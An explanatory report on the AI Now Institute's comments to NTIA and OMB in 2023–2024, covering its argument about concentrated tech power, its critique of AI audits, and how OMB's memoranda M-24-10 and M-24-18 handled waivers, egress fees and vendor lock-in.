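# Sarah Myers West and AI Now's submissions on US federal AI policy, 2023–2024

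## What did the Biden administration ask about AI, and who answered for AI Now?

The AI Now Institute is a US research institute that studies the social consequences of artificial intelligence and of the industry that builds it. In 2023 and 2024, the Biden administration asked the public how to hold AI developers accountable, how federal agencies should govern their own use of AI, and what to do about powerful models whose weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's output) anyone can download. AI Now, led by Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, based its answers to all three questions on the argument that a handful of very large technology companies control most of what is needed to build AI, and that a policy that leaves this control in place will do little about the harms.

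### How a request for comment works

The administration asked through requests for comment. An agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, with a list of questions or a draft text and a deadline. Anyone may respond, and agencies normally post the responses on a public website, Regulations.gov. Commenters can skip questions and raise issues the agency didn't ask about. The Office of Management and Budget's *Request for Comments on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2023), for instance, contains eight questions and an invitation to comment on anything else relevant to the draft.

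A public comment gives the officials who draft a text an argument, a fact or proposed wording. Journalists and congressional staff can also use it, but it cannot make the agency do anything. When an agency writes a regulation, courts expect it to answer the significant comments, and a commenter whom it ignored can sue on that ground. None of these consultations was meant to produce a regulation, so AI Now did not have that option.

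AI Now's submission was one of more than 1,440 comments on the first consultation, and an employee read every one, according to NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024). About 1,250 came from individuals writing for themselves. Roughly 175 came from organisations or people writing on their behalf. Of these, industry sent 48%, advocacy nonprofits 37% and research bodies 15%. That is about 84 comments from industry and 65 from advocacy nonprofits.

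The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) is a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on technology policy but cannot regulate AI companies. Its consultations lead to reports, which are only advisory, as the Reason Foundation's *AI model openness is a question for the market, not regulators* (2024) points out. Goodman's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (2024), which NTIA published at the end of its first inquiry, makes eight recommendations, mostly for others to carry out. One is that federal agencies should require independent evaluations of high-risk AI systems where needed, though the same passage acknowledges that some agencies would need new legal powers to do so. Even a commenter who persuaded NTIA on every point would therefore still have had to persuade another agency or Congress.

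The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is part of the White House, and its memoranda bind most federal agencies. The draft it published in November 2023 would have required agencies to follow minimum practices before using AI in ways that affect people's rights or safety. Changing the draft's wording could therefore change what a benefits office or a border agency has to do. The policy would not bind AI companies directly, but it would affect them as suppliers to agencies. It would also last only as long as the White House wanted it to. In January 2025, the new White House ordered officials to find and undo actions under Biden's AI order that conflicted with its own policy.

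### The order and the three consultations

NTIA's accountability inquiry came first, half a year before Biden's order. Its Federal Register notice (2023) was about AI "assurance", meaning evidence that would convince outsiders that an AI system is legal, effective and safe. Much of the notice concerned audits and assessments. NTIA asked 34 questions and reported roughly 1,447 comments just after the deadline (NTIA, 2023).

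Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, came next. It covers topics from patent guidance to veterans' healthcare, and it directed OMB to tell federal agencies how to govern their use of AI. It also required each agency to name a Chief AI Officer within 60 days of OMB's memorandum, according to EPIC's *Civil Society Letter re White House OMB RFC on Advancing Governance Innovation* (2023). Two statutes, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act, also gave OMB a legal basis for the memorandum. Unlike the order itself, OMB's draft was open to public comment, as JD Supra's *OMB Memorandum on AI Executive Order* (2023) notes.

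NTIA's task was narrower. Section 4.6 of the order told the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NTIA, to consult the public and report to the president on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. The order's definition, which NTIA reproduced in its request for comment, covers models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. NTIA had to cover both benefits and risks and recommend policy. NTIA (2024) counted 332 comments, under a quarter of the number on accountability.

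| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April 2023 | AI Now publishes *Confronting Tech Power* |
| 13 April 2023 | NTIA opens its accountability consultation |
| 12 June 2023 | Accountability comments due |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| 3 November 2023 | OMB publishes its request for comment on the draft memorandum |
| 5 December 2023 | Comments to OMB due |
| 26 February 2024 | NTIA's open-weight request appears in the Federal Register |
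| 27 March 2024 | Open-weight comments due; NTIA publishes its accountability report |
| 30 July 2024 | NTIA publishes its open-weight report |

Commenters had 60 days to respond to NTIA on accountability, but only 32 days for OMB's draft and 30 for open weights. Such short comment periods probably favour organisations that have already worked out their positions, as AI Now had.

Section 5.3 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) also told agencies making AI policy to use their powers to promote competition, including by "addressing risks arising from concentrated control of key inputs". It encouraged the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, to consider using its existing powers, including its power to make rules. The section repeatedly qualifies its instructions with "as appropriate" and sets no test for when control is too concentrated.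 Still, by the end of October 2023, federal policy addressed, at least on paper, a concern close to AI Now's central one.

### AI Now, Kak and Myers West

Meredith Whittaker and Kate Crawford founded AI Now in 2017, after a White House-hosted symposium, according to the encyclopedia article *Amba Kak*. The institute spent its early years at New York University and has been independent since mid-2022. It is funded by foundations and takes no money from corporate donors, including technology companies.

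Kak is a lawyer who worked on policy at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, before joining AI Now in 2019 as director of global policy. She became executive director in 2022. Myers West has a doctorate in communication from the University of Southern California and was a research scholar at AI Now, where she studied labour, platform accountability and the history of the technology industry. The two now run the institute as co-executive directors. Their theme has not changed much. In September 2026, Kak was calling on AI Now's press page for a regulatory structure that "doesn't rely on this industry's permission to do its job".

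Both had also worked inside the government. FTC chair Lina Khan announced that Kak, Myers West and Whittaker were joining the agency. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Khan Brings on AI Policy Advice From NYU Researchers* (2021) dates the announcement to 19 November 2021. The FTC's press release gives Kak and Myers West the title of Senior Advisor on Artificial Intelligence and places them in an "informal AI Strategy Group" that was to work with the agency's technologists and policy experts. Kak's term ended in 2022, so AI Now's leaders were already known to the administration when the institute wrote to it a year later. This makes influence harder to trace, since people who have worked in government can make their case there without filing anything.

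AI Now Institute's *AI Now Submission to the Office and Management and Budget*, from December 2023, uses "we" for the institute, and AI Now's page for it lists no individual author, so its positions and wording are AI Now's rather than Myers West's own. *Confronting Tech Power* has two named authors, Kak and Myers West. They published it two days before NTIA opened the accountability docket, so it cannot have been written as an answer to NTIA's questions. However, the Center for American Progress (2023), a liberal think tank, cited it in the footnotes of its own comment to the docket.

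### The argument about concentrated power

*Confronting Tech Power* (Kak and Myers West, 2023), which has the series title *2023 Landscape*, also makes the general argument most clearly. The argument starts from the enormous amounts of data and computing power needed to train and run large AI models. Companies that already watch billions of people through their consumer products have the data. Only a handful of companies run their own computing infrastructure at the necessary scale, and everyone else rents from them. Kak and Myers West call AI start-ups "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech" because they license server capacity from large tech companies and mostly compete to be bought by one.

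They add a third, political advantage to data and computing. If US officials see the large AI companies as assets in a race with China, they will be inclined to help the companies and reluctant to restrain them. Distribution, or how a model reaches its customers, is not one of the three advantages they list, but they discuss it in their chapter on large models. The same companies sell ready-made models through their cloud services (Amazon's AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure), so a rival may depend on them both to train its models and to sell them.

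If the federal government required every company to assess its AI system for bias, write up the results and show them to an auditor, a giant company could easily afford to comply. It would still own the same data and data centres, and its customers and competitors would depend on it just as much. Kak and Myers West also argue that such rules can crowd out stronger ones. Their example is Washington state's facial recognition law, which passed with Microsoft's support and required audits and stakeholder engagement, when many advocates wanted a ban on police use. Kak and Myers West preferred bright-line rules, which forbid or require a specific thing outright, along with limits on data collection, tougher merger control and a requirement that companies show a product is fit for release.

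The same docket contained part of a serious reply to AI Now. In its *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a market-oriented research centre, argued that society already has accountability mechanisms that will apply to AI, and that NTIA should identify sustained market failures, if there are any, before proposing more. By that standard, AI Now's premise is incomplete. The fact that few firms own the inputs does not show that they are abusing their position, still less that concentration causes the harms people complain about. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects disabled applicants does the same damage whether Google or a ten-person company built it. Breaking up Google would not fix the tool, but a compulsory test before use might. In its open-weight request, NTIA suggested another weakness in AI Now's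 premise, which is that freely available models could reduce concentration by letting small firms build on work they could never have paid for.

Kak and Myers West write that, in an ideal world, audits and disclosure would accompany clear standards and outright prohibitions. They object that auditing keeps turning up as the main policy. They also offer some evidence that companies can use their control of inputs against competitors, citing a press report that Microsoft had threatened to restrict access to its Bing search data for customers developing rival AI products.

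But the reply does weaken the broader claim that little can improve until a few firms stop dominating AI's inputs. AI Now's own model for regulating AI is finance, where it says there is now wide agreement that large firms should have to demonstrate compliance with the rules. Demonstrating compliance is a process, and finance also has very large firms. If process rules can restrain a very large bank, concentration alone does not make them useless for a very large AI company. Who has to prove what, and whether anybody can stop the product when the proof is missing, seem to matter more. The case that a few firms dominated the inputs in 2023 is strong, but the case for the broader claim is much weaker, and not all of AI Now's specific proposals to the government depend on it.

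### How to tell whether anyone listened

Uptake means that an agency's final text contains something AI Now wanted. Uptake alone is very weak evidence that AI Now caused the agency to include it. The evidence can be graded as citation, movement or agreement.

Citation is the best evidence of influence. If the agency names AI Now in its final text or footnotes, somebody there read the work and found a use for it. But the staff may have cited it as one of six references for a point they had already settled on, or as an example of a view they were rejecting, so the context of the citation matters too.

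Movement means that the text changed between draft and final in the direction AI Now had asked for. This can be checked for OMB, which published a full draft memorandum, but not for NTIA, which published questions rather than a draft. Even for OMB, movement is weak evidence of AI Now's influence, because other groups commented on the same draft and some of them will have wanted the same changes.

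Agreement is the weakest evidence of influence, because it shows only that the final text matches AI Now's position. It is most likely to mislead on competition. Section 5.3 of the order had directed agencies to address concentrated control before AI Now wrote to OMB. In its submission, AI Now appeals to that priority and asks OMB to be "more specific in its competition provisions", which implies that the draft already had some. A paragraph on competition in the final memorandum would therefore be evidence of almost nothing, but a new and specific clause, such as one on the fees that cloud companies charge customers for moving their data out, would be worth taking seriously.

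## Why did AI Now doubt that audits could hold AI companies to account?

*Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits*, a chapter of *Confronting Tech Power*, argues that audits were becoming the standard answer to AI's harms before anyone had settled what an auditor should look for. The chapter is the best statement of AI Now's position. No comment from the institute has turned up in NTIA's accountability docket, and it may not have filed one.

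An algorithmic audit checks an AI system against some standard, and AI Now sorts audits by who does them. In a first-party audit, a company's own staff examine its product. In a second-party audit, the company hires an outside firm, such as Deloitte, PwC or a specialist start-up. Third-party auditors are journalists, academics and others with no contract with the company.

AI Now doubts that audits should be at the centre of public policy, especially when a company audits itself or hires a contractor to do it. It does think highly of what third-party auditors have done, including Gender Shades, a 2018 MIT project that tested commercial facial analysis software, and ProPublica's 2016 investigation of the risk scores that US courts use for defendants.

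### What would the auditor check?

AI auditors mostly have no equivalent of the accounting rules that financial auditors check a company's accounts against. AI Now's main example is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires audits of the largest online platforms for "systemic risks to fundamental rights". That phrase could cover almost anything, so an auditor can narrow it to the issues that threaten the company least. Deloitte had already proposed using its own methods in the absence of "specific parameters and audit methodology". Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithmic auditing firms, has ruled out ever "auditing Facebook" because its harms are too diffuse for any template.

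Tests for bias are the most developed part of the field, but AI Now criticizes them too. A developer's laboratory test can measure whether a hiring tool scores men and women equally, but not what a manager does with the scores. AI Now argues that people tend to defer to such tools and that managers can hide behind them. A tool can also pass every test and still do something it shouldn't. AI Now quotes the researchers Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald: "even if a system executes its task perfectly, would it be just?"

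AI Now contrasts these broad audits with the inspections that regulators carry out when they suspect a company of breaking a particular law. Australia's competition regulator, for example, took the hotel-comparison site Trivago to court for misleading consumers. Trivago had advertised itself as a way to find the cheapest room. The law defined the offence, and the regulator had one question to answer, which was whether Trivago's algorithm ranked offers by price. The algorithm also gave weight to the fees that booking sites paid Trivago, and in 2020 the court found against the company. In such cases, AI Now adds, regulators can also weigh the technical findings against other evidence, including testimony from executives.

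But somebody still had to work out what Trivago's algorithm did, which is an audit in the ordinary sense. The case therefore suggests that an audit can hold a company to account if a law already defines the harm and somebody has the power to act on the result, which is a narrower conclusion than "moving beyond audits". The regulator also acted only after consumers had used the site, and it had a case only because Australia already banned misleading conduct. Where no law covers a harm, there is no violation for a narrow inspection to find, but a broad audit might still reveal the problem.

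### Who does the work, and who writes the test?

Many critics of technical audits want to involve the people a system affects and give independent researchers access to company data. AI Now supports access and wants legal protection for researchers who collect data from websites without permission. But it worries that laws will rely on this work instead of imposing duties on companies. Academics and community groups, who have the least money, would then have to find the harms, while the companies that caused them waited for the results.

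The companies would also control access. AI Now says they could define "researcher" narrowly, call a request too burdensome, or review findings before publication. In August 2021, Meta disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on Facebook.

Microsoft, Google, Meta, IBM and Amazon had all publicised their own internal auditing tools or similar initiatives. These depend on management's support, which can end quickly. Twitter disbanded its ethics team after Elon Musk took over in 2022, and Microsoft laid off its AI ethics and society team in March 2023, a month before AI Now published the chapter.

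Finally, AI Now argues that process rules are displacing bright-line rules. Companies object less to audits than to bans, so campaigners and officials put their effort into audits, which seem more achievable. AI Now cites a 2022 House hearing at which Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce called prescriptive regulation "premature" and supported voluntary frameworks.

This is the weakest step in the argument. Crenshaw's testimony shows that business prefers voluntary rules to binding ones, but not that legislators would have passed bans if nobody had offered them audits. The EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament adopted in March 2024, bans some uses of AI outright and requires assessments of others, so a legislature can do both. Washington state's facial recognition law is better evidence for AI Now's argument, but it is only one law.

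### "Zero Trust AI Governance"

In August 2023, AI Now published an alternative, *Zero Trust AI Governance*, with the advocacy group Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). The name comes from computer security, where a "zero trust" network assumes that no user is safe and checks every one. In the passages Goodman quotes in NTIA's report, the three groups argue that "companies should have to prove their AI offerings are not harmful". They oppose relying on companies' good will, on audits after a product is on the market, or on underfunded agencies and injured users having to prove harm. They add that frameworks based mainly on auditing tend to strengthen the industry's leaders, overburden small businesses and make it harder for regulators to enforce the law. They are especially critical of audits by a company's own staff or hired contractors.

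Audits would still be needed if the burden of proof shifted to companies. A company would have to prove its case with tests, and somebody would have to check those tests against a standard, which AI Now says is missing. But if the law only requires an audit, a company can commission a vague one and go on selling the product. Requiring the company to prove safety first should keep a product with only a vague audit off the market. That is an advantage where the possible harm is serious, but it could also keep out useful products whose makers can't afford the proof.

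EPIC, at least, saw no conflict between this proposal and better audits. Two months earlier, EPIC (2023) had commended NTIA for looking into audits and impact assessments and recommended specific disclosures to require of companies.

### What NTIA recommended

NTIA's March 2024 report describes accountability as a chain. First, companies disclose and document what they have built and give outsiders suitable access. Independent evaluators then use this information to test the system. Finally, courts, regulators and customers use the evaluations to impose consequences. Goodman says the early links are not enough: "Disclosure alone does not make an AI actor accountable."

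NTIA's eight recommendations follow the chain. In three, it asked federal agencies for guidance on audits and auditors, standard disclosures, and how liability law applies to AI. In two, it asked for public investment in research and in the people, data and computing power that evaluators need. The other three would create requirements or new powers. In one of these, NTIA called for independent evaluation of high-risk systems, in some cases before release. Under another, the government would build up expertise that works across sectors and could keep registers of high-risk systems, incidents and audits. Under the third, it would require its suppliers to follow sound AI practices.

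NTIA agreed with much of AI Now's account of the problems. It warned that companies can gain undue influence over the auditors they pay, and that industry dominates the bodies that write technical standards. Just buying the standards that commenters had cited would cost more than $1,700. NTIA also acknowledged that standards bodies are poorly placed to settle disputes about values. An audit for racial bias, for instance, needs a rule on how much difference between groups is acceptable, and NTIA concluded that law or regulation has to set such limits.

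NTIA's most practical answer to the lack of standards was to start with companies' claims about their own products. An auditor can often give a yes or no answer to whether a system performs as its maker claims, and consumer protection law already punishes false claims. The Trivago case worked similarly. The weakness of this approach is that companies choose their own claims, so an auditor has little to check when a company promises little. NTIA therefore also wanted audits against independent criteria, though it admitted that the methods needed more research.

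AI Now got much less of what it wanted on market power. It sees concentration as a cause of AI's other harms. NTIA listed "undue concentration of power and economic benefits" as one of many potential harms, and none of its eight recommendations sets out to reduce it. The closest is a recommendation for more public computing power and data for researchers and businesses. NTIA also warned that compulsory licensing before release could protect established companies from new competitors, an objection that also applies to *Zero Trust AI Governance*.

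### How NTIA used AI Now's work

Goodman cites AI Now at least three times, always for *Zero Trust AI Governance* and never for a comment in the docket. The most favourable citation is in the main text, where NTIA itself says that companies should be responsible for proving that their systems work as claimed and are trustworthy, then quotes the three groups' demand for proof. But others had told NTIA much the same. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2023) opens with the principle that designers and deployers must demonstrate that their products are safe and effective.

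The other two citations are odder. In a footnote, NTIA lists AI Now among those who wanted mandatory accountability measures, beside a passage in which AI Now and its partners attack frameworks that rely on auditing. Later, NTIA quotes their suspicion of "any regulatory regime that hinges on voluntary compliance" to support mandatory independent evaluations. The quotation is fair, since the three groups' sharpest criticism was of audits that companies run or buy themselves. But NTIA used that criticism to argue for stronger audits, while AI Now wanted policymakers to depend on audits less.

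Ellen P. Goodman, the report's principal author, had also criticised audits before. In November 2022, she and Julia Tréhu published a paper on "audit-washing", the use of weak audits to make a system look better than it is. AI Now cited the paper in the chapter and took the Deloitte example from it. Kak and Myers West also thank an Ellen Goodman, apparently the same person, in *Confronting Tech Power*. Goodman and AI Now therefore shared ideas and probably knew each other's work. This is not evidence that AI Now influenced the report, because Goodman had made the criticism first.

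### The case for compulsory audits, and the case against

Several groups in the docket shared AI Now's distrust of self-regulation but still supported audits if they were compulsory and independent. The AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, asked for mandatory audits. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, wanted outside audits of companies that build foundation models, before and after release. Data & Society, a research institute, argued in *Response to the NTIA’s Request for Comment on AI Accountability Policy* (Oduro, Singh and Metcalf, 2023) that people cannot protect themselves without a legal right to inspect systems and demand changes. It also wanted alternative funding for audits, to limit conflicts of interest. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy asked in *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) for "multiple, overlapping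 mechanisms", so that accountability would not depend on any one of them.

These groups have a good answer to much of AI Now's critique. A law can make an audit compulsory, change who pays for it and protect the auditor's right to publish. Financial auditing, which NTIA examined at length, offers some support for this approach. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board in 2002 to register, inspect and discipline the firms that audit public companies. NTIA judged the resulting system relatively effective, despite its critics. But financial auditors also rely on detailed accounting standards. Congress could create a similar board for AI fairly quickly, but developing comparable standards would take much longer.

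The HR Policy Association, which represents large employers, opposed compulsory outside audits partly because there were no mature, accepted standards for measuring bias. AI Now reached the opposite conclusion from the same premise. The Chamber of Commerce said an audit could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, though another group of commenters replied that this was modest compared with the cost of developing the system.

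The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objected to putting any of the burden on developers. It told NTIA that regulators should concentrate on "operators", the organisations that deploy an algorithm, because they make the decisions that matter most to society. On this view, an employer should answer for the hiring tool it uses. AI Now's own point that laboratory tests miss the context of use partly supports this. But an employer may not know what data the developer used to train the tool, and only the developer can fix a fault in the underlying model. NTIA's decision to hold both responsible seems right.

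### Evaluators inside the company

The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became the nonprofit METR, wanted outsiders to have much more access to the companies. It pointed NTIA to the example of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which places a team inside every major bank in the city. It also argued that auditors need as much access to a model as a thief would have after stealing it, because otherwise they can't tell what a determined attacker could do with it.

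Companies have accepted some of this voluntarily. Goodman noted in 2024 that the largest ones were embracing red-teaming, in which outside researchers attack a system to find its weaknesses. METR and Apollo Research, another evaluation group, have since evaluated OpenAI's models. AI Now's prediction that audits would become a box-ticking exercise fits this work less well, because the tester is trying to make the system fail.

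The objection about control holds up much better. AI Now had warned about companies reviewing research before publication, and NTIA had a similar worry that a red-team bound by a nondisclosure agreement can tell the public less about what it found. Such secrecy may well be reasonable when it protects trade secrets or security, but it keeps readers from judging the findings. Evaluators who work under an agreement with the company are also not third-party auditors in AI Now's sense. An AI company can stop inviting evaluators in, whereas a bank can't refuse its examiners, who have legal powers. Kak was objecting to this kind of dependence on companies in September 2026 when she called for regulation that doesn't need the industry's permission.

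## What did AI Now want changed in the rules for the government's own use of AI?

Myers West publicly welcomed Biden's order. AI Now Institute's *Biden Signs Executive Order to Oversee and Invest in AI* reproduces a statement she texted to a reporter, in which she praised the White House for setting the tone on labour, civil rights, privacy and competition. She said nobody can deal with AI's future risks "without adequately dealing with the present". She was concerned that companies were trying to set a "self-regulatory tone", and wanted strong enforcement to follow so that they would not lead the debate. She didn't name anything the order had left out.

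Some of the order's opponents also argued that it would hurt competition. Axios' *Biden signs AI executive order, sparking agency work* (2023) quotes one who expected it to end up "stifling new companies and competitors". This is similar to AI Now's point that a giant company can afford compliance more easily than a small one.

Two days after the order, OMB released a draft memorandum that gave AI Now something more specific to criticise. In its submission that December, AI Now made two broad claims, one about waste and the other about market power.

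### Waste and waivers

AI Now's first claim was that OMB's draft *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) could encourage "reckless, wasteful and misguided adoption of AI". The draft required large agencies to publish a strategy for removing barriers to AI and increasing their "AI maturity". AI Now replied that adopting AI does not automatically make an agency more efficient, and that nobody had tested the benefits of some uses. It pointed to a multimillion-dollar border-agency contract for software that was supposed to detect emotions, using methods that scientists regard as pseudoscience. It wanted agencies to ask first whether a task needed AI at all, and how buying it would affect competition.

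AI Now also worried that agencies would use waivers to escape their obligations. Under the draft, an agency had to follow minimum practices, such as real-world testing, or stop using the AI. But its Chief AI Officer could waive a practice for a particular system after a written risk assessment, if the officer found that the practice would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The waiver lasted as long as the agency used the system, though the officer had to reassess it if conditions changed significantly.

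AI Now had good reason to worry. The same officer was supposed to advocate AI's benefits within the agency, and so might not be the best judge of whether a test was an unacceptable impediment.

### False fraud accusations in Michigan

AI Now cited Michigan as its example of costly automation. In 2013, the state's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to look for fraud by benefit claimants. It compared claimants' records with their employers' and treated many discrepancies as fraud, often without staff checking the case. The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud decisions that MiDAS had made alone and found that 93% of them, almost 21,000, were wrong. In October 2022, Michigan's attorney general announced a $20 million settlement with accused people whose wages or tax refunds the state had taken.

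AI Now cites the settlement as a case in which litigation cost taxpayers more than automation had saved them. The $20 million alone isn't enough to show this, because we would also need to know how much Michigan had saved. The case is better evidence for testing a system before relying on it. Because 93% of the decisions were wrong, a caseworker who checked just 20 by hand could have expected to find 18 or 19 mistakes.

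However, OMB's rules would not have applied to MiDAS. In its published reply to the comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), OMB declined to extend the rules to states that run federally funded programmes. It also declined to cover automated decision systems in general, because some of them don't use AI. OMB's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, and much of MiDAS probably worked that way. The Michigan case supports testing, but it also shows that an agency can do great harm with software that no AI policy covers.

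### Lock-in to dominant firms

AI Now's second claim was that telling every agency to adopt AI could deepen their dependence on a few companies. The submission calls the government a significant buyer, citing a study that put federal spending on AI at $3.3 billion in fiscal 2022. But Amazon's cloud business alone took in about $80 billion in 2022, so federal purchasing was unlikely to reshape the market by itself. It could more plausibly protect the agencies themselves. AI Now proposed five measures.

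AI Now's most concrete proposal was about egress fees, which cloud companies charge customers for moving data out. It wanted these fees to be zero or no more than the transfer costs the company. At five cents a gigabyte, for example, an agency would pay $50,000 to move a petabyte (a million gigabytes) to a competitor. This might deter a small office from switching, but a large agency would probably spend far more rewriting its software to run on another company's cloud.

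For that reason, AI Now's request for interoperability probably mattered more. AI Now wanted outside services to connect seamlessly to a dominant firm's systems, on the same terms as the firm's own products. An agency could then replace one component without replacing everything. AI Now was also concerned that if much of the government depends on one supplier, one failure can spread widely, and it cited a similar warning about finance from Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

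AI Now also wanted to limit vendors' access to agency data. A company that trains its commercial products on government records gets an advantage its competitors can't buy. AI Now asked for strict data security and for agencies to consider the advantages a vendor already had in fields such as healthcare and finance.

The fourth proposal concerned the National AI Research Resource, a programme led by the National Science Foundation to give researchers computing power and data. AI Now had opposed its design since October 2021, when it published *Democratize AI? How the National AI Research Resource Falls Short* with Data & Society. The two institutes argued that building the resource on large technology companies' infrastructure would strengthen the companies whose dominance the resource was supposed to offset. By 2023, AI Now was asking for conditions on the pilot so that the benefits would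 not go directly to dominant firms. The pilot began in January 2024 with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among its partners.

Finally, AI Now asked for an evaluation of how much each agency depended on particular companies. An agency may not know that ten others rely on the same cloud provider, perhaps through a subcontractor. Without this evaluation, it would be hard to tell whether the other four measures were working.

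### What OMB changed

OMB received 208 submissions. It published the final memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), on 28 March 2024.

OMB changed the text most on waivers. It removed the sentence that let a waiver last for as long as the agency used the AI. Chief AI Officers now had to certify every year that each waiver was still valid, and agencies had to publish a summary of each one with its justification, where law and policy allowed. In its reply, OMB said it made these changes because some commenters thought the officers had too much discretion. Those commenters had suggested publishing waivers, reviewing them periodically, setting time limits or abolishing them, and OMB adopted the first two. The grounds for a waiver stayed the same, and nobody outside the agency had to approve one.

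This moves towards what AI Now wanted, but AI Now can't take much of the credit, because OMB's reply doesn't name any commenters and many similar organisations had also written to OMB. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Priorities for Office of Management and Budget Memorandum on Agency Use* (2024) links to comments from the American Civil Liberties Union, EPIC, Data & Society and the Center for American Progress, among others.

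OMB made fewer concessions on adoption. EPIC (2023) had also asked it to remove or revise the provisions that promoted AI. OMB replied that under the draft, agencies would already decide from evidence whether AI suited a task, and it kept "AI maturity" as a goal. But the final memorandum contains a version of the test AI Now wanted. Agencies must document the expected benefits of a rights-impacting or safety-impacting system and should not use it unless those benefits "meaningfully outweigh" the risks. If an agency can't measure the benefits, it should show that AI suits the task better than the alternatives.

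OMB left most purchasing questions for later. M-24-10 only makes recommendations about contracts. OMB's *Request for Information* (2024), published alongside it, asked the public how agencies should buy AI responsibly. It is unclear whether AI Now answered this second request, but its December submission had already addressed much of the same subject matter.

The result was OMB's memo M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), dated 24 September. The White House announced it on 3 October in *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024), which listed a competitive marketplace among the memo's aims.

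| AI Now's request | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-24-18 (September 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| No routine waivers | Yearly certification and a public summary | Recognises waivers under M-24-10 |
| Check that AI is needed | Benefits should meaningfully outweigh risks | System must suit its expected use, as far as practicable |
| Egress fees at zero or cost | Not mentioned | Services without egress fees, where relevant and practicable |
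| Interoperability | Recommended, for example across clouds | Required as far as practicable |
| Limits on vendors' use of agency data | Agencies should consider barring training on it without permission | Contracts should permanently bar training commercial AI on it without consent |
| Conditions on the National AI Research Resource | Mentioned only as a way to share models and data | Most purchases for research are exempt |
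| Count of dependence on particular firms | Not required | A working group whose findings would inform plans for a more diverse supplier base |

Of these provisions, the clause on egress fees most closely resembles AI Now's proposals, though it is not evidence that AI Now persuaded OMB. OMB chose the stricter of AI Now's two options, no fees rather than fees at cost, but the idea was already widespread. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, had named egress fees as a competition problem in October 2023, and in early 2024 Google, Amazon and Microsoft each stopped charging them to customers who were leaving their clouds entirely. OMB gives no source for the clause, and it had invited comments on questions rather than a draft.

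On interoperability, M-24-18 lists equal access for other businesses "on comparable terms" among the practices agencies should look for in a vendor. This is very close to AI Now's request, but agencies were only encouraged to consider it. OMB's limits on data would stop a vendor from gaining a new advantage through a contract, but would not reduce the advantages it already had.

AI Now got the least on two of its requests. One concerned the research pilot, which the National Science Foundation ran, so AI Now was partly asking the wrong agency. OMB was unlikely to welcome the other, a count of the government's dependence on AI suppliers, but could have granted it. Agencies already had to list their uses of AI every year, and adding the main suppliers to that list would not have been very hard.

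### The case for fewer rules

Other commenters thought the draft was already too strict. OMB described their objections without naming them. Some said the definitions of rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI were broad enough to cover harmless uses. Many thought agencies could not comply by August 2024, and OMB moved the deadline to 1 December. Others said nobody could fully document the training data of very large models, and that trying might expose trade secrets. OMB answered that a "sufficient" description would do, but it kept some requirements because flawed training data can make a system perform badly. One commenter doubted that OMB had the legal authority to make agencies stop using AI at all.

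These objections suggest that AI Now's two claims mostly leave out the harm caused by delay. If a system could help an agency decide veterans' claims in days rather than months, every month of extra assessment would hurt the people who were waiting. AI Now objected to routine waivers rather than all waivers, so it could accept an exception in such a case. But an official who has to defend a waiver in public every year may avoid some that are justified. That risk seems acceptable when a mistake could deprive someone of their benefits, but much less so for a tool that summarises news articles. OMB's approach of attaching the heaviest duties to uses that affect rights or safety therefore makes sense, although it depends on officials classifying the uses honestly.

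There is also a case against some of the purchasing rules. OMB encouraged agencies to favour vendors that avoid bulk pricing, minimum spending and exclusive discounts, because such deals concentrate spending on one company. But a very large customer normally wants a bulk discount, and an agency that gives it up will pay more now in return for more choice later, which is worth little if it never switches vendors. Making software work on several clouds also takes engineers, whom many agencies lack. The phrase "where relevant and practicable" lets agencies take these problems into account, but it also gives an easy excuse to those that don't want to make the effort.

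### After the order's revocation

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that the policies agencies had adopted under the order remained in effect. Trump began a review of those policies three days later with Executive Order 14179. The two statutes that predated Biden's order still required OMB to give agencies some guidance on AI, and OMB replaced both memoranda on 3 April 2025.

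M-24-18 covered new contracts for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI from 1 December 2024. For other AI, it applied only to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 23 March 2025, 180 days after the memorandum. The clause on egress fees was therefore in force for only eleven days for most AI purchases.

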